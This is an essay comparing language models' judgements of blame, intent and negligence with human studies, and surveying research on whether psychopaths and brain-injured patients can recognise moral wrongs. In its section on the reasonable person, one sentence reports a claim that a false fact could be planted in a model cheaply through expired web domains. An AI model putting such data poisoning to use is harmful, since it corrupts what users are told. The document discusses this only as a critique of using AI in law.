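People are much more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, a pattern psychologists call the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In a typical story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. People tend to say that he killed them intentionally. If the side effect is good and Bill cares just as little about it, they are much less inclined to say that he brought it about intentionally. Under the Model Penal Code, Bill causes the deaths knowingly but not purposely, because killing babies was not his aim.

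In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave 80 such stories to three open models and asked for ratings from 0 (unintentional) to 10 (fully intentional). They tested each model after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and after finetuning, which further trained it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

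| | Harmful side effect | Good side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finetuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B, finetuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, finetuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

The human figures come from an earlier study of 22 people who read 20 of the stories, so the comparison is rough. A larger Gemma model had a gap of 6.07 after finetuning, almost twice the human gap.

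A lawyer would want to correct for this before using such a model to judge who acted on purpose. However, the models were not given the Code's definitions, and might have applied them properly if they had been. Replacing the hidden state at a single layer with the one from the pretrained version removed the gap almost completely, and the patched models lost little of their general ability.

### Motive

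People also care why someone acted. A doctor who reports a colleague does so on purpose, whether out of duty or spite. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (September 2026), Wu and Dreher asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to judge a doctor who either keeps quiet about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of 125 and 742 people had judged the same doctor in an earlier study.

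The models did well by the usual measure, as their average ratings of the doctor's moral character correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller group. But the models and the group differed over the doctor's motives. The table shows how much the average rating changed, on a six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| | People | Range across the five models |
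|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought the doctor who reported the fraud was no keener to help others than the one who kept quiet, and rather more hostile. Every model treated reporting as a sign of wanting to help. People who thought the doctor wanted to harm a colleague also rated the doctor's character lower, but this link was weaker in four of the five models. The difference may be partly due to the models' ratings bunching near the top of the scale, which can hide a relationship.

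A judge with this habit might trust a malicious accuser too much. But it is hard to say whether people or models judge whistleblowers' motives more accurately, because the doctor is fictional and has no real motives to check their answers against.

The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because each one compares only four pairs of averages, one pair for each thing the doctor could do. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92, yet it gave almost the same moral character score to the doctor who stayed silent (4.09) and the doctor who went to the newspaper (4.08), a distinction most people would think was the point of the story.

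Averages also don't show how much the answers differ. Wu and Dreher had each model answer every version of the story as 200 different people, who varied in age, gender and student status. Depending on the model, 45 to 71 per cent of the responses still had the top mark for every question about duty. A jury made up of copies of one model would probably disagree much less than twelve people would.

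### Responsibility without fault

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) tested what models do with a judgement of responsibility once they have made it. In its scenario, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no bad habits, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly, which may have contributed to the illness. The researchers tested nineteen versions of twelve models, because seven of the models ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

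People in an earlier study rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models averaged 4.43. The thinking versions of the models also stayed close to people's ratings of Patient B's responsibility for the disease and for being denied the kidney, while the other versions gave lower ratings. When the question used the word "fault", both kinds of model gave much lower ratings than people did.

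People and models differed most over who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6 per cent gave it to Patient A. The thinking versions of the models did so 9.4 per cent of the time and the others 24.7 per cent, and nearly all the models most often chose to leave it to chance. The models also rated the unfairness of deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Two exceptions were Llama-4-Scout, which almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave the kidney to Patient B about a fifth of the time, something hardly anyone in the human study did.

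Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a causal judgement with the evaluative part of blame suppressed. A simpler reading is that someone can blame a heavy drinker for his failing liver or kidneys and still think that hospitals should not allocate organs according to blame. The researchers grant that there is no consensus on the ethics of allocating organs this way. They also examined the reasoning that the thinking versions wrote out. Where a model had rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose chance, the text usually mentioned the responsibility first and then set it aside for the sake of fairness.

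Training may explain part of the pattern. Developers use human feedback to steer models away from answers that look discriminatory, and a lottery is a safe answer. Hosseini and colleagues think this cannot be the whole explanation, because the models' answers also describe the alternative as unfair and do not change when the models reason for longer. Their argument is not decisive, since the same training could teach a model both to avoid a choice and to describe it as unfair. The low ratings for "fault" suggest that the models tend to avoid condemning people, which would matter more in a courtroom than in a transplant unit.

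When the researchers varied what Patient B had known about the risk, people's ratings barely changed. The models applied a stricter standard of culpability, and their ratings fell sharply when Patient B had not known and had no easy way to find out. They fell about as far when somebody had given Patient B false information. This standard is close to what philosophers call the epistemic condition on responsibility, and many philosophers would agree with the models here rather than with the public. But the models' ratings hardly differed between a patient who knew of the risk and one who could easily have learned of it. That is roughly the distinction between the reckless pharmacist and the negligent one, although a patient who risks his own kidneys has not wronged anyone else.

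In a few models, though not most, the preference for a lottery also depended on the treatment, which the averages do not show. Without its thinking mode, Claude Haiku left the choice to chance in every trial about kidneys and lung cancer, but it gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85 per cent of trials. In the hip story, smoking had not caused the patient's condition but did make recovery harder. For these few models, the likely benefit of the operation seems to have mattered more than who deserved it.

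### The reasonable person

A language model might be able to estimate how much trouble a reasonable person would take, which is one of the standards missing from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) proposes using models to estimate what ordinary people consider reasonable, and tests the idea by repeating three published experiments with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

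One experiment was about negligence. Law textbooks usually explain reasonable care in terms of costs and benefits. Under the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the original experiment, people's judgments depended more on whether others usually take the precaution, and so did the models' judgments. The models would therefore judge a pharmacist who skips an inexpensive, useful check to be less negligent if most pharmacists skip it too.

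In the other two experiments, ordinary opinion again differs from the textbooks, and the models again followed ordinary opinion, so they were probably not just reciting legal doctrine. In one, both people and models treated lies about the basic nature of a transaction as undermining consent more than lies about details that matter more to the person deceived. In the other, both saw hidden fees in a contract as more enforceable than fair. Arbel also found that the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. They exaggerated some effects and understated others.

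A judge who used such a model to decide what is negligent would still have to decide whether common practice should count. Hand himself wrote in 1932 that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that, strictly speaking, common prudence is never the measure of what is reasonable. If every pharmacy in a town stopped checking boxes, the town's pharmacists might say in a survey that they saw nothing wrong with it. Arbel accepts a version of this point and suggests that judges use the models as they would a dictionary, and be free to depart from them if they give a reason.

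Others object to using models even to look up the ordinary meaning of words. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the hope that models can make judging more objective by supplying evidence of what ordinary people understand. One speaker at a panel reported on by Harvard Law School said that language models fail an "ordinary reader test" because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. She also cited work by Google researchers suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model by spending $60 on expired web domains. Surveys of people have faults too, but it is harder to tamper with every respondent's answers at once.

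### In the jury room and on the bench

In most of these experiments, the stories state what the person knew and wanted, whereas courts have to infer it. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial, based on a real case against a teenager, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as jurors. The main issue was whether he had shared other people's criminal intent or had merely been there. Claude argued that his presence and an ambiguous reaction under stress did not prove shared intent beyond reasonable doubt. Grok was undecided at first, but all three eventually agreed to acquit. In the real case, the judge had quickly convicted him, and the state's court of appeals had upheld the conviction.

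A single trial cannot establish whether the chatbots or the courts were right. It does show that a system can contribute to an argument about someone's state of mind, including with requests for proof of it. UNC School of Law also reports a deeper doubt from Matthew Kotzen, chair of the university's philosophy department. He thinks a system must represent the world to apply a standard such as reasonable doubt, and that it is far from clear that models trained to predict words do so.

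In *Judge AI*, the best-known comparison with human judges, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The participant decides an appeal in a war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the experiment's four versions, the defendant comes across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either fits precedent or conflicts with it.

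The sympathetic portrayal of the defendant influenced the federal judges, who were less bound by precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored it. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited, describes how the two tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

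Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested a newer model on a more ordinary case. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 and 61 federal judges considered a passenger's injury in a road accident. They had to decide which state's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law took the form of a strict rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, but the judges did not. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. However, a perfect score on a choice-of-law question is little evidence of whether GPT-5 could grade anyone's culpability.

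GPT-4o may have ignored the defendant's appeal for reasons other than a lack of sympathy. Law students in the original experiment also followed precedent and ignored sympathy, though they were presumably as capable of feeling sorry for someone as the judges were. The students had learned that the right way to decide a case is to apply the law, and they had not yet spent years seeing what happens when a court does so.

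Posner offers a similar explanation for the models. In the lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that models learn the "official story" of the law from published opinions, which set out precedents and statutes but seldom mention that the judge felt sorry for someone. A model that imitates these opinions will therefore appear unmoved, whether or not it feels anything. Posner does not think this makes the models better judges, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench.

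### Memory, wording and the person asking

A model that gives a human-like answer about blame may be repeating one from its training data, which could well include the articles in which psychologists published the standard stories and their results. Arbel compares this to a student who has memorised the answer key. Researchers can make recall less useful by writing new stories or altering old ones. Liu (2026) did this in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, a study of whether a victim's apparent virtue or a person's prestige affects a model's sentencing.

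Memory is less likely to explain the results of *Judge AI*. Spamann and Klöhn had already published the judges' decisions, so if GPT-4o had been recalling the experiment, it would probably have predicted better how judges would rule.

New stories bring a different problem, because models are good at inferring what answer the user wants. If the prompt hints that two cases should be judged differently, the model may judge them differently for that reason. If both cases appear together, it can adjust one answer to fit the other. Arbel deals with this by running thousands of separate sessions and randomly assigning each one a version of the story. The sessions share no memory, so the model can't fit its answer in one session to its answer in another.

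People who ask a chatbot about their own quarrels do not take such precautions. They tell their own side, and the answer they want is usually obvious. A model that adapts to its user would tend to excuse them. *Examining Social Attribution* cannot show how strong that tendency is. Some of its material comes from people asking whether they were in the wrong, but it replaced everyone in the posts with fictional characters, so the models were judging strangers. A model could do well on that test and still judge its own user poorly.

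Small changes of wording can also affect the models' judgments, though not always the same changes that affect people's. Hosseini and colleagues found that the models' ratings fell when "fault" replaced "responsible", while people answered much the same either way. Changing the original wording to "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" did not alter the preference for a lottery. In Wu and Dreher's study, people who read about the fraud as something they had heard about later saw less duty in the doctor's motives than those who read about it as a recent event in their own team. The models' answers barely differed between the two versions. The two groups of people also differed in age and in how they were recruited, so the wording may not explain the difference between them.

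A judge has to give reasons for a verdict, and an appeal court can reject a correct verdict that rests on bad reasons. Language models give fluent reasons too, but Posner said it is unclear whether those reasons actually produced the decision, and Wu and Dreher give the same warning about model-generated explanations. This weakens the evidence from the kidney study, where the models wrote that they were setting responsibility aside out of fairness. Researchers can test more directly what drives a verdict by altering a model's hidden states, but so far they have used this method to study blame only in fairly small models.

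### Learning from people who feel

Language models learn from text that includes angry letters, confessions, apologies, victims' accounts and arguments about who was to blame, so none of these systems is a purely logical machine. If a model rates the pharmacist who kills on purpose as worse than the one who never noticed the box, it may be repeating a distinction that people drew partly because they resented one and pitied the other. Getting this right would not show that someone could reach the same verdict by reasoning alone, in a world where nobody had ever felt resentment or remorse.

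The Knobe effect complicates this explanation. If models learned human patterns of blame from text alone, the pretrained versions should already have shown the effect, but they hardly did. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the tendency was present in the text but stayed hidden because learning to predict words does not require a consistent moral position. Finetuning may then have brought it out by rewarding coherent answers that people like. Another possibility is that pretrained models are bad at answering questions with a number. Their average ratings for both kinds of story were mostly near the middle of the scale, as one would expect if the question had little effect on their answers.

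On either explanation, people influenced the finetuned models twice, first by writing the text and then by shaping which answers the models learned to give. The effect also shows that human influence does not always make a model better at judging guilt. Bill's state of mind is the same whether his gadget harms babies or helps them, and the models rated the two cases differently only after training on human preferences.

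*Examining Social Attribution* included a program closer to a logical machine, which applied the rules of attribution theory to the facts of each story. The program could not read the stories, so people had to tell it whether each person in them acted freely, foresaw the harm or had a duty to prevent it. Psychologists had derived its rules by studying how humans blame one another.

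## Can someone who feels nothing recognise a moral wrong?

Language models learned to grade blame from people who have feelings, so their success doesn't show whether feeling is necessary. People with weak moral emotions provide a different test. Some have felt little guilt or sympathy all their lives, and others lost some of their capacity for emotion through a brain injury. All of them feel something, but they are the closest human equivalent psychologists have to an unfeeling judge. Philosophers have argued about them for decades because two old theories of morality lead us to expect different things of them.

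### Feeling or reason

Sentimentalists hold that moral concepts depend on feeling. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that people who examine a deliberate murder will find motives, wishes and actions, but no wrongness until they notice their own disapproval. He argued that reasoning about the relations between facts does not reveal the wrongness either. A sapling that grows up and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody condemns the sapling. Hume considered the objection that the child chose to kill, and replied that the choice is only a different cause of the same relation.

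Adam Smith applied this approach to blame in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). An observer imagines being in the victim's place and shares the victim's resentment, but also considers the offender's motives. The offender deserves punishment if an impartial spectator would go along with the resentment. On this view, an observer incapable of resentment could not tell when punishment was deserved.

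People often make moral judgements without feeling much, which is a difficulty for the view that such judgements require feeling. A magistrate hearing her hundredth burglary case may feel little. The philosopher Jesse Prinz answers that a moral judgement expresses a sentiment, a standing disposition to feel emotions such as anger or guilt, and the magistrate still has that disposition. Shaun Nichols gives feeling a smaller role. He thinks people learn rules against harming others, and that their distress at suffering makes those rules seem more serious than rules of etiquette.

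Rationalists hold that reasoning can be enough to recognise a moral wrong. Immanuel Kant thought that anyone could test a principle by asking whether everyone could act on it. A false promise fails this test, because if everyone made false promises when it suited them, nobody would believe a promise. Kant also described a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but helps them because he recognises that he ought to. Jeanette Kennett drew a parallel with autism in 2002, arguing that many autistic people have trouble with empathy but are still conscientious, because they care about having reasons and applying them consistently.

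The best argument for rationalism may be that people correct their feelings. The driver who could not have avoided the child can come to see that he is not guilty while still feeling guilty, so he must be using some standard other than that feeling. Hume and Smith would say that he is using the calmer feelings of an impartial observer. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), Joshua May gives reasoning a larger role. He argues that making people feel disgusted before asking them a moral question barely changes their answers, and that emotions mostly affect moral judgement by drawing attention to facts that people then reason about.

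If the sentimentalists are right, someone who has never had moral feelings should lack moral concepts or have only an imitation of them, whereas rationalists would expect that person to judge normally as long as their reasoning is sound. This is hard to test because imitation can be very good. Prinz says that psychopaths seem to comprehend morality but do not possess moral concepts, or at least not ours. A psychopath who correctly says that murder is wrong is therefore not a counterexample to his view.

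### Who counts as a psychopath

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the modern idea of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). He described patients who were intelligent and outwardly normal but unmoved by other people's joys and sorrows, and he compared them to the colourblind. In 1991 the psychologist Robert Hare published the checklist that most prison researchers now use. An assessor interviews the prisoner, reads the files, and gives up to two points for each of 20 items. The items cover personality traits such as glibness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse, and behaviour such as irresponsibility and juvenile crime. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40.

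Someone can therefore reach the threshold for psychopathy without scoring anything for lack of remorse. Some psychologists also object to counting crimes at all, since a criminal record may result from a callous personality rather than be part of it. Outside prisons, researchers mostly use self-report questionnaires and treat psychopathy as a matter of degree. A "high" scorer in a group of students may be nothing like the men Cleckley described.

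A high score does not mean that a person feels no emotion, either. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologist R. J. R. Blair and his colleagues measured the skin responses of 18 psychopathic prisoners to pictures. Sackris reports in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that these prisoners reacted less than other prisoners to crying faces but did not differ from them in their reactions to threats, such as a shark's open mouth.

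### Hitting and talking in class

Blair also ran the experiment that did most to interest philosophers in psychopaths. It used a task that psychologists had devised for children, which Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame*. The child hears about some misbehaviour and says whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would then be fine but hitting would not. Adults call both wrong, so a child cannot pass by repeating what adults say.

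In 1995 Blair gave the task to ten men in a secure institution whom he had classed as psychopaths. Six of them failed to draw the distinction as other people do. They tended to say that everything on the list would be wrong, whoever allowed it, which Blair had not expected. One explanation is that psychopaths do not empathise with victims and so cannot see that causing suffering is wrong even when an authority allows it. That would fit the results better if the men had treated hitting as leniently as other people treat talking. Sackris suggests that men locked up for their crimes may have wanted to seem especially moral.

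In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) repeated the test with 109 offenders, using a forced-choice format to discourage answers meant to impress. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the offenders' performance, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

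Sackris goes further and says that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, count several studies that did find a difference, though they agree that the results are inconsistent. Even a perfect score would not refute Prinz, because an offender who privately sees nothing wrong with hitting people could pass if he knew what everyone else thought.

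### Dilemmas, reasons and fear

The largest body of evidence uses other tests. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and others asked people to rank or give reasons for a moral decision. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychopathy therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

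Even that may be too high, because the average correlation was 0.18 in the published samples and 0.03 in the seven unpublished ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The link with moral reasoning is significant according to the paper's abstract, but the correlation in its results section is 0.10, with a p-value of 0.11, which does not meet the usual standard for significance.

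Also, the atypical answers may not have been mistakes. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to kill one person to save several as a sign of deficit, but a utilitarian would call it the right answer. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) points out that the standard dilemmas cannot show why someone gives that answer. A person may care a great deal about the people saved or very little about the person killed. The answer may also reflect a readiness to act, since sacrificing someone in these dilemmas usually requires action.

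Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that the wording of the question also matters. They asked 102 French students about cases such as diverting deadly fumes from 53 hospital patients to one. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to say it was acceptable. The effect on choice was small, and the students were mostly young women with ordinary scores. If the result holds more widely, psychopathy may affect what people are prepared to do more than what they judge to be right. A study of offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found no meaningful link between total scores on a psychopathy checklist and moral decisions, although separate components of psychopathy were linked to those decisions in different ways.

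The evidence is somewhat clearer on how much weight people give to harm. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male offenders how far they supported various moral concerns. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to loyalty, authority or purity. When Marshall and colleagues pooled studies of this kind, they found a correlation of −0.26 between psychopathy and concern about harm. They decline to call this a deficit, because the questionnaire measures preferences. It could still be harmful in a judge, because someone who knows that endangering a patient is wrong but gives it little weight will find more risks justifiable than other people do.

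Cardinale and Marsh suspected that most tests had asked about the wrong kind of harm. People can memorise the rule against injuring others, but may need some sensitivity to distress to see what is wrong with frightening them. In the first of three studies, 40 adults rated how acceptable it was to say various things to another person. Those with more psychopathic traits tended to rate threats such as "You better watch your back" as more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35). Psychopathy was not reliably linked to their ratings of how much physical harm matters. Because the first study measured fear and harm with quite different questionnaires, the researchers wrote matched stories for the other two, and report the same pattern. The samples were small and drawn from a university and the surrounding area.

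Cardinale and Marsh also quote a psychopathic sex offender who was asked why he had not empathised with his frightened victims. He replied that he had been frightened himself "and it wasn't unpleasant". If a robber threatened a shop assistant and told her to open the safe, a judge like this offender might underestimate both how much the threat harmed her and how hard it was for her to refuse.

### Reading the offender's mind

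To tell purpose from recklessness, a judge has to work out what someone else knew and wanted. Blair (2005) argued that psychopaths can do this but have difficulty with one kind of emotional empathy, while autistic people have more trouble working out what others think.

*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested the first half of that claim by combining 42 studies with a total of 7,463 participants. The tasks included recognising false beliefs and matching photographs of people's eyes to words for mental states. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse, but the correlation of −0.126 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation. In the samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions alone, the correlation was −0.107 and not statistically significant. Most of the studies were too small to show much individually,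 since half had no more than about a 22 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

A weakness this slight would not stop someone from inferring a defendant's intentions. It also did not depend on whether the task was about beliefs or emotions. If psychopaths had trouble only with feelings, one would expect the weakness to be greater on tasks about emotions.

### A reaction in under a second

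Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the philosophers behind the forced-choice study, thinks that asking psychopaths what is wrong will never settle whether they can recognise moral wrongs, because they may be lying. His paper *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes a priming task designed to avoid this problem. In a priming task, one word influences a person's response to whatever comes next. If people have an automatic negative attitude to wrongdoing, a word like "murder" should push them towards a negative response before they have time to think. A statistical method then separates this automatic push from deliberate control.

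Prisoners with low psychopathy scores showed the expected effect. The effect was much weaker or absent in those with high scores, although unpleasant words with no moral meaning affected them normally. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and he also applies this conclusion to their legal responsibility. His account gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to know how far to trust the result.

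The conclusion also depends on treating a fast negative reaction as part of moral understanding. Sinnott-Armstrong based the method on research into implicit bias, which found that people who sincerely believe in racial equality can have automatic reactions that favour one race. Few would say that these people do not understand what is wrong with racism. If people can understand a moral wrong despite having the wrong automatic reaction, they may also be able to understand it without having any reaction. If the priming studies hold up, they do support the claim that high scorers reach the verdict "murder is wrong" by a different route.

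### Larsen's objection

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, believes that researchers never established that the deficits exist. Sackris reports that a 2020 systematic review by Larsen and colleagues covered 25 years of research and found clinically diagnosed psychopaths and controls "equally capable" of moral judgement.

Larsen also challenges the claim that psychopaths have abnormal brains, which lawyers have put before juries. In 2009 the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl told the jury in the murder case of Brian Dugan that a psychopath's choices were not necessarily informed by emotion as other people's are. *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* describes how Larsen and three colleagues collected every study of brain structure and checklist psychopathy published since 2000. Of the 791 effects in those studies, 64 per cent were null, meaning the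 researchers found no significant difference. In 45 review articles, the average share of null effects was 9 per cent, and 19 of the reviews mentioned none.

Those figures count heavily against the reviews, but less strongly against the idea that there is some difference in brain structure. If psychopathy had nothing to do with brain structure, and researchers reported everything they tested, about 95 per cent of the effects should be null. Larsen replies that the significant results often point in opposite directions and may be due to drug use, medication or head injuries.

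Brain research suggests that people judge moral questions with the same general abilities they use for other questions. Sackris argues that if there is no separate moral faculty, a person cannot lose it while keeping the rest. He adds that dull emotions could not explain a purely moral deficit, because they would also make everyday choices difficult, such as what to have for lunch. But a person might lack one ingredient that matters mostly in moral cases. Colourblind people have trouble with traffic lights because they lack a type of cell in the eye, not because they lack a separate faculty for traffic lights. A weak response to other people's distress could similarly impair moral judgment even if there is no separate moral faculty.

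Defenders of the diagnosis think Larsen has gone too far. The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* quotes Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist in Seattle, who says that ethical clinicians give evidence for their scores and that Larsen ignores a good deal of nuance. Richards also complains that Larsen offers no convincing alternative explanation of why a small number of people commit so many crimes. The lack of a rival theory does not make the checklist valid, though his complaint may be fair as one about criminology.

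If Larsen is right, neither side can make much use of psychopaths. Sentimentalists lose their favourite example of someone whose lack of feeling destroys moral judgement. Rationalists can say that people who score high on the checklist judge normally, but if those people have little in common except their offences, many of them may have ordinary moral feelings.

### Failed attempts and accidents

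None of these measures tests culpability judgements directly, but a simple kind of story does. A woman stirs white powder into a friend's coffee. In different versions, the powder is sugar or poison, and she believes it is one or the other. If she mistakes sugar for poison, she has tried to kill her friend and failed. If she mistakes poison for sugar, the death is an accident. A judge who cares about mens rea should condemn the failed attempt and excuse the accident.

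In 2010 Liane Young and her colleagues gave stories like these to nine patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This region at the front of the brain, above the eyes, helps people respond emotionally to things they only think about. The patients judged failed attempts to harm, including attempted murder, to be more morally permissible than other people did. The researchers proposed that because people can't see an intention and have to infer it, the patients could not produce the usual emotional response to something so abstract when nobody had been hurt. In 2012 Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues also found that patients with this kind of damage rely too heavily on outcomes.

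The patients' judgments are probably the best evidence that a judge of culpability needs emotion. The patients could follow the stories, but they would have been too lenient with a pharmacist who meant to kill a customer and picked up a harmless box by mistake. However, there were very few patients. The injury may also have done more than dull their emotions, by making it harder to combine what someone believed with what happened, which is a problem of reasoning as much as of feeling.

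In 2011, Joseph Moran, Young and others reported a different mistake in a small group of autistic adults who could pass a standard test of understanding false beliefs. When these adults judged accidents, they gave less weight than other people did to the person's innocent belief and more to the harm. They would have been too hard on the pharmacist whose supplier put the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled box. A 2013 study by Marine Buon and colleagues used cartoons instead of written stories and found only subtle difficulties. The two studies suggest that a judge can know what someone believed and still give it too little weight. Neither is about a lack of moral feeling, and many autistic people feel guilt and sympathy strongly.

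Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) then gave the same kind of stories to 20 psychopathic prisoners and 25 other prisoners. They wanted to explain why earlier research had found normal moral knowledge in people who behave very badly. The two groups differed only in their judgments of accidents, which the psychopaths found more permissible. The researchers attributed this to a failure to appreciate what the victim had suffered.

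The psychopaths' greater readiness to excuse accidents could equally be called an improvement. The person in an accident story has done nothing culpable, and the Model Penal Code would excuse her. Ordinary people hesitate to do so, apparently because they are thinking about the dead friend. On this one question, the psychopaths came closer to what the law requires of a judge. Their answers and those of the brain-injured patients suggest that emotion can both help and hinder moral judgment, since horror at an intention makes people take attempts seriously, while pity for a victim makes it harder to excuse the person who caused the harm. Participants in all three experiments were asked how permissible an act was, though, and might have answered differently if asked how much blame the person deserved.

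### Knowing that and understanding why

Most of these tests require a verdict, which a person can get from someone else. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. A friend with good judgement tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking it through. If the friend is right and reliable, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Eleanor would need to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and to do the same in similar cases where the reasons were slightly different.

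A judge who had only Eleanor's kind of knowledge could handle routine cases, because someone reliable could tell the judge that handing over an unchecked box is wrong and roughly how serious it is. But suppose a pharmacist skips the check because a customer is struggling to breathe at the counter and needs an inhaler now. The rule exists to protect patients, and following it here might kill one. A judge who knows the rule but not the reason for it may call the pharmacist reckless. To apply the Code's word "unjustifiable", a judge must weigh the reasons, so grading culpability in unfamiliar cases requires understanding in Hills's sense.

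Hills's list of abilities does not mention emotion. A pharmacist who cannot feel guilt could in principle have every ability on it, and so could explain exactly why another pharmacist was to blame. Laura Callahan argued in 2018 that full moral understanding also involves being emotionally engaged and motivated by the reasons one sees. That sounds right for people deciding how to live, but it is less clear what emotion and motivation would add to judging another person's act if the judge really had all the other abilities.

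Sentimentalists can reply that they will not all be present. Someone unmoved by fear or pain may recite the right explanation but fail to notice that it applies to an unfamiliar case. A colourblind driver can obey traffic lights by remembering that red is at the top, but this method fails at a junction where the lights are side by side. The findings about fear fit this reply fairly well, since the high scorers seemed to know the familiar rule about injury but to miss something that people rarely teach as a rule.

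The studies that asked for reasons give sentimentalists less support. Marshall and colleagues combined five samples and found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less priority to reasons based on general ethical principles (a correlation of −0.22). But someone may understand a reason and still rank it low, and a 1977 study found that psychopaths scored higher than other people in a moral reasoning interview.

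### From people to machines

If people with little guilt or sympathy judge most wrongs normally, strong moral feelings are probably not necessary at the moment of judgement. This does not show that a being with no feelings could do the same. The men in Blair's experiment reacted to threats, and presumably also got angry, wanted things and hated being cheated. A man who feels nothing for an assault victim can also remember how being hit felt.

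They also grew up among people who felt more than they did. Parents, teachers and courts repeatedly told them which acts were wrong and reacted when they committed them. Most patients with ventromedial damage had years of normal feeling before they were injured. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike patients injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about moral questions as well as behaving badly. This suggests that people may need feeling to learn morality, even if they can later manage with less of it. With only two cases, though, it is hard to rule out that the injuries impaired learning more generally.

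Like a psychopath, a language model takes its moral standards from people who feel. But it has no memory of being hit and may have no feelings at all, so good results from psychopathic prisoners are only weak evidence of what it can do. There is no human comparison for a machine that had to work out what is wrong without human testimony, because nobody has grown up that way.

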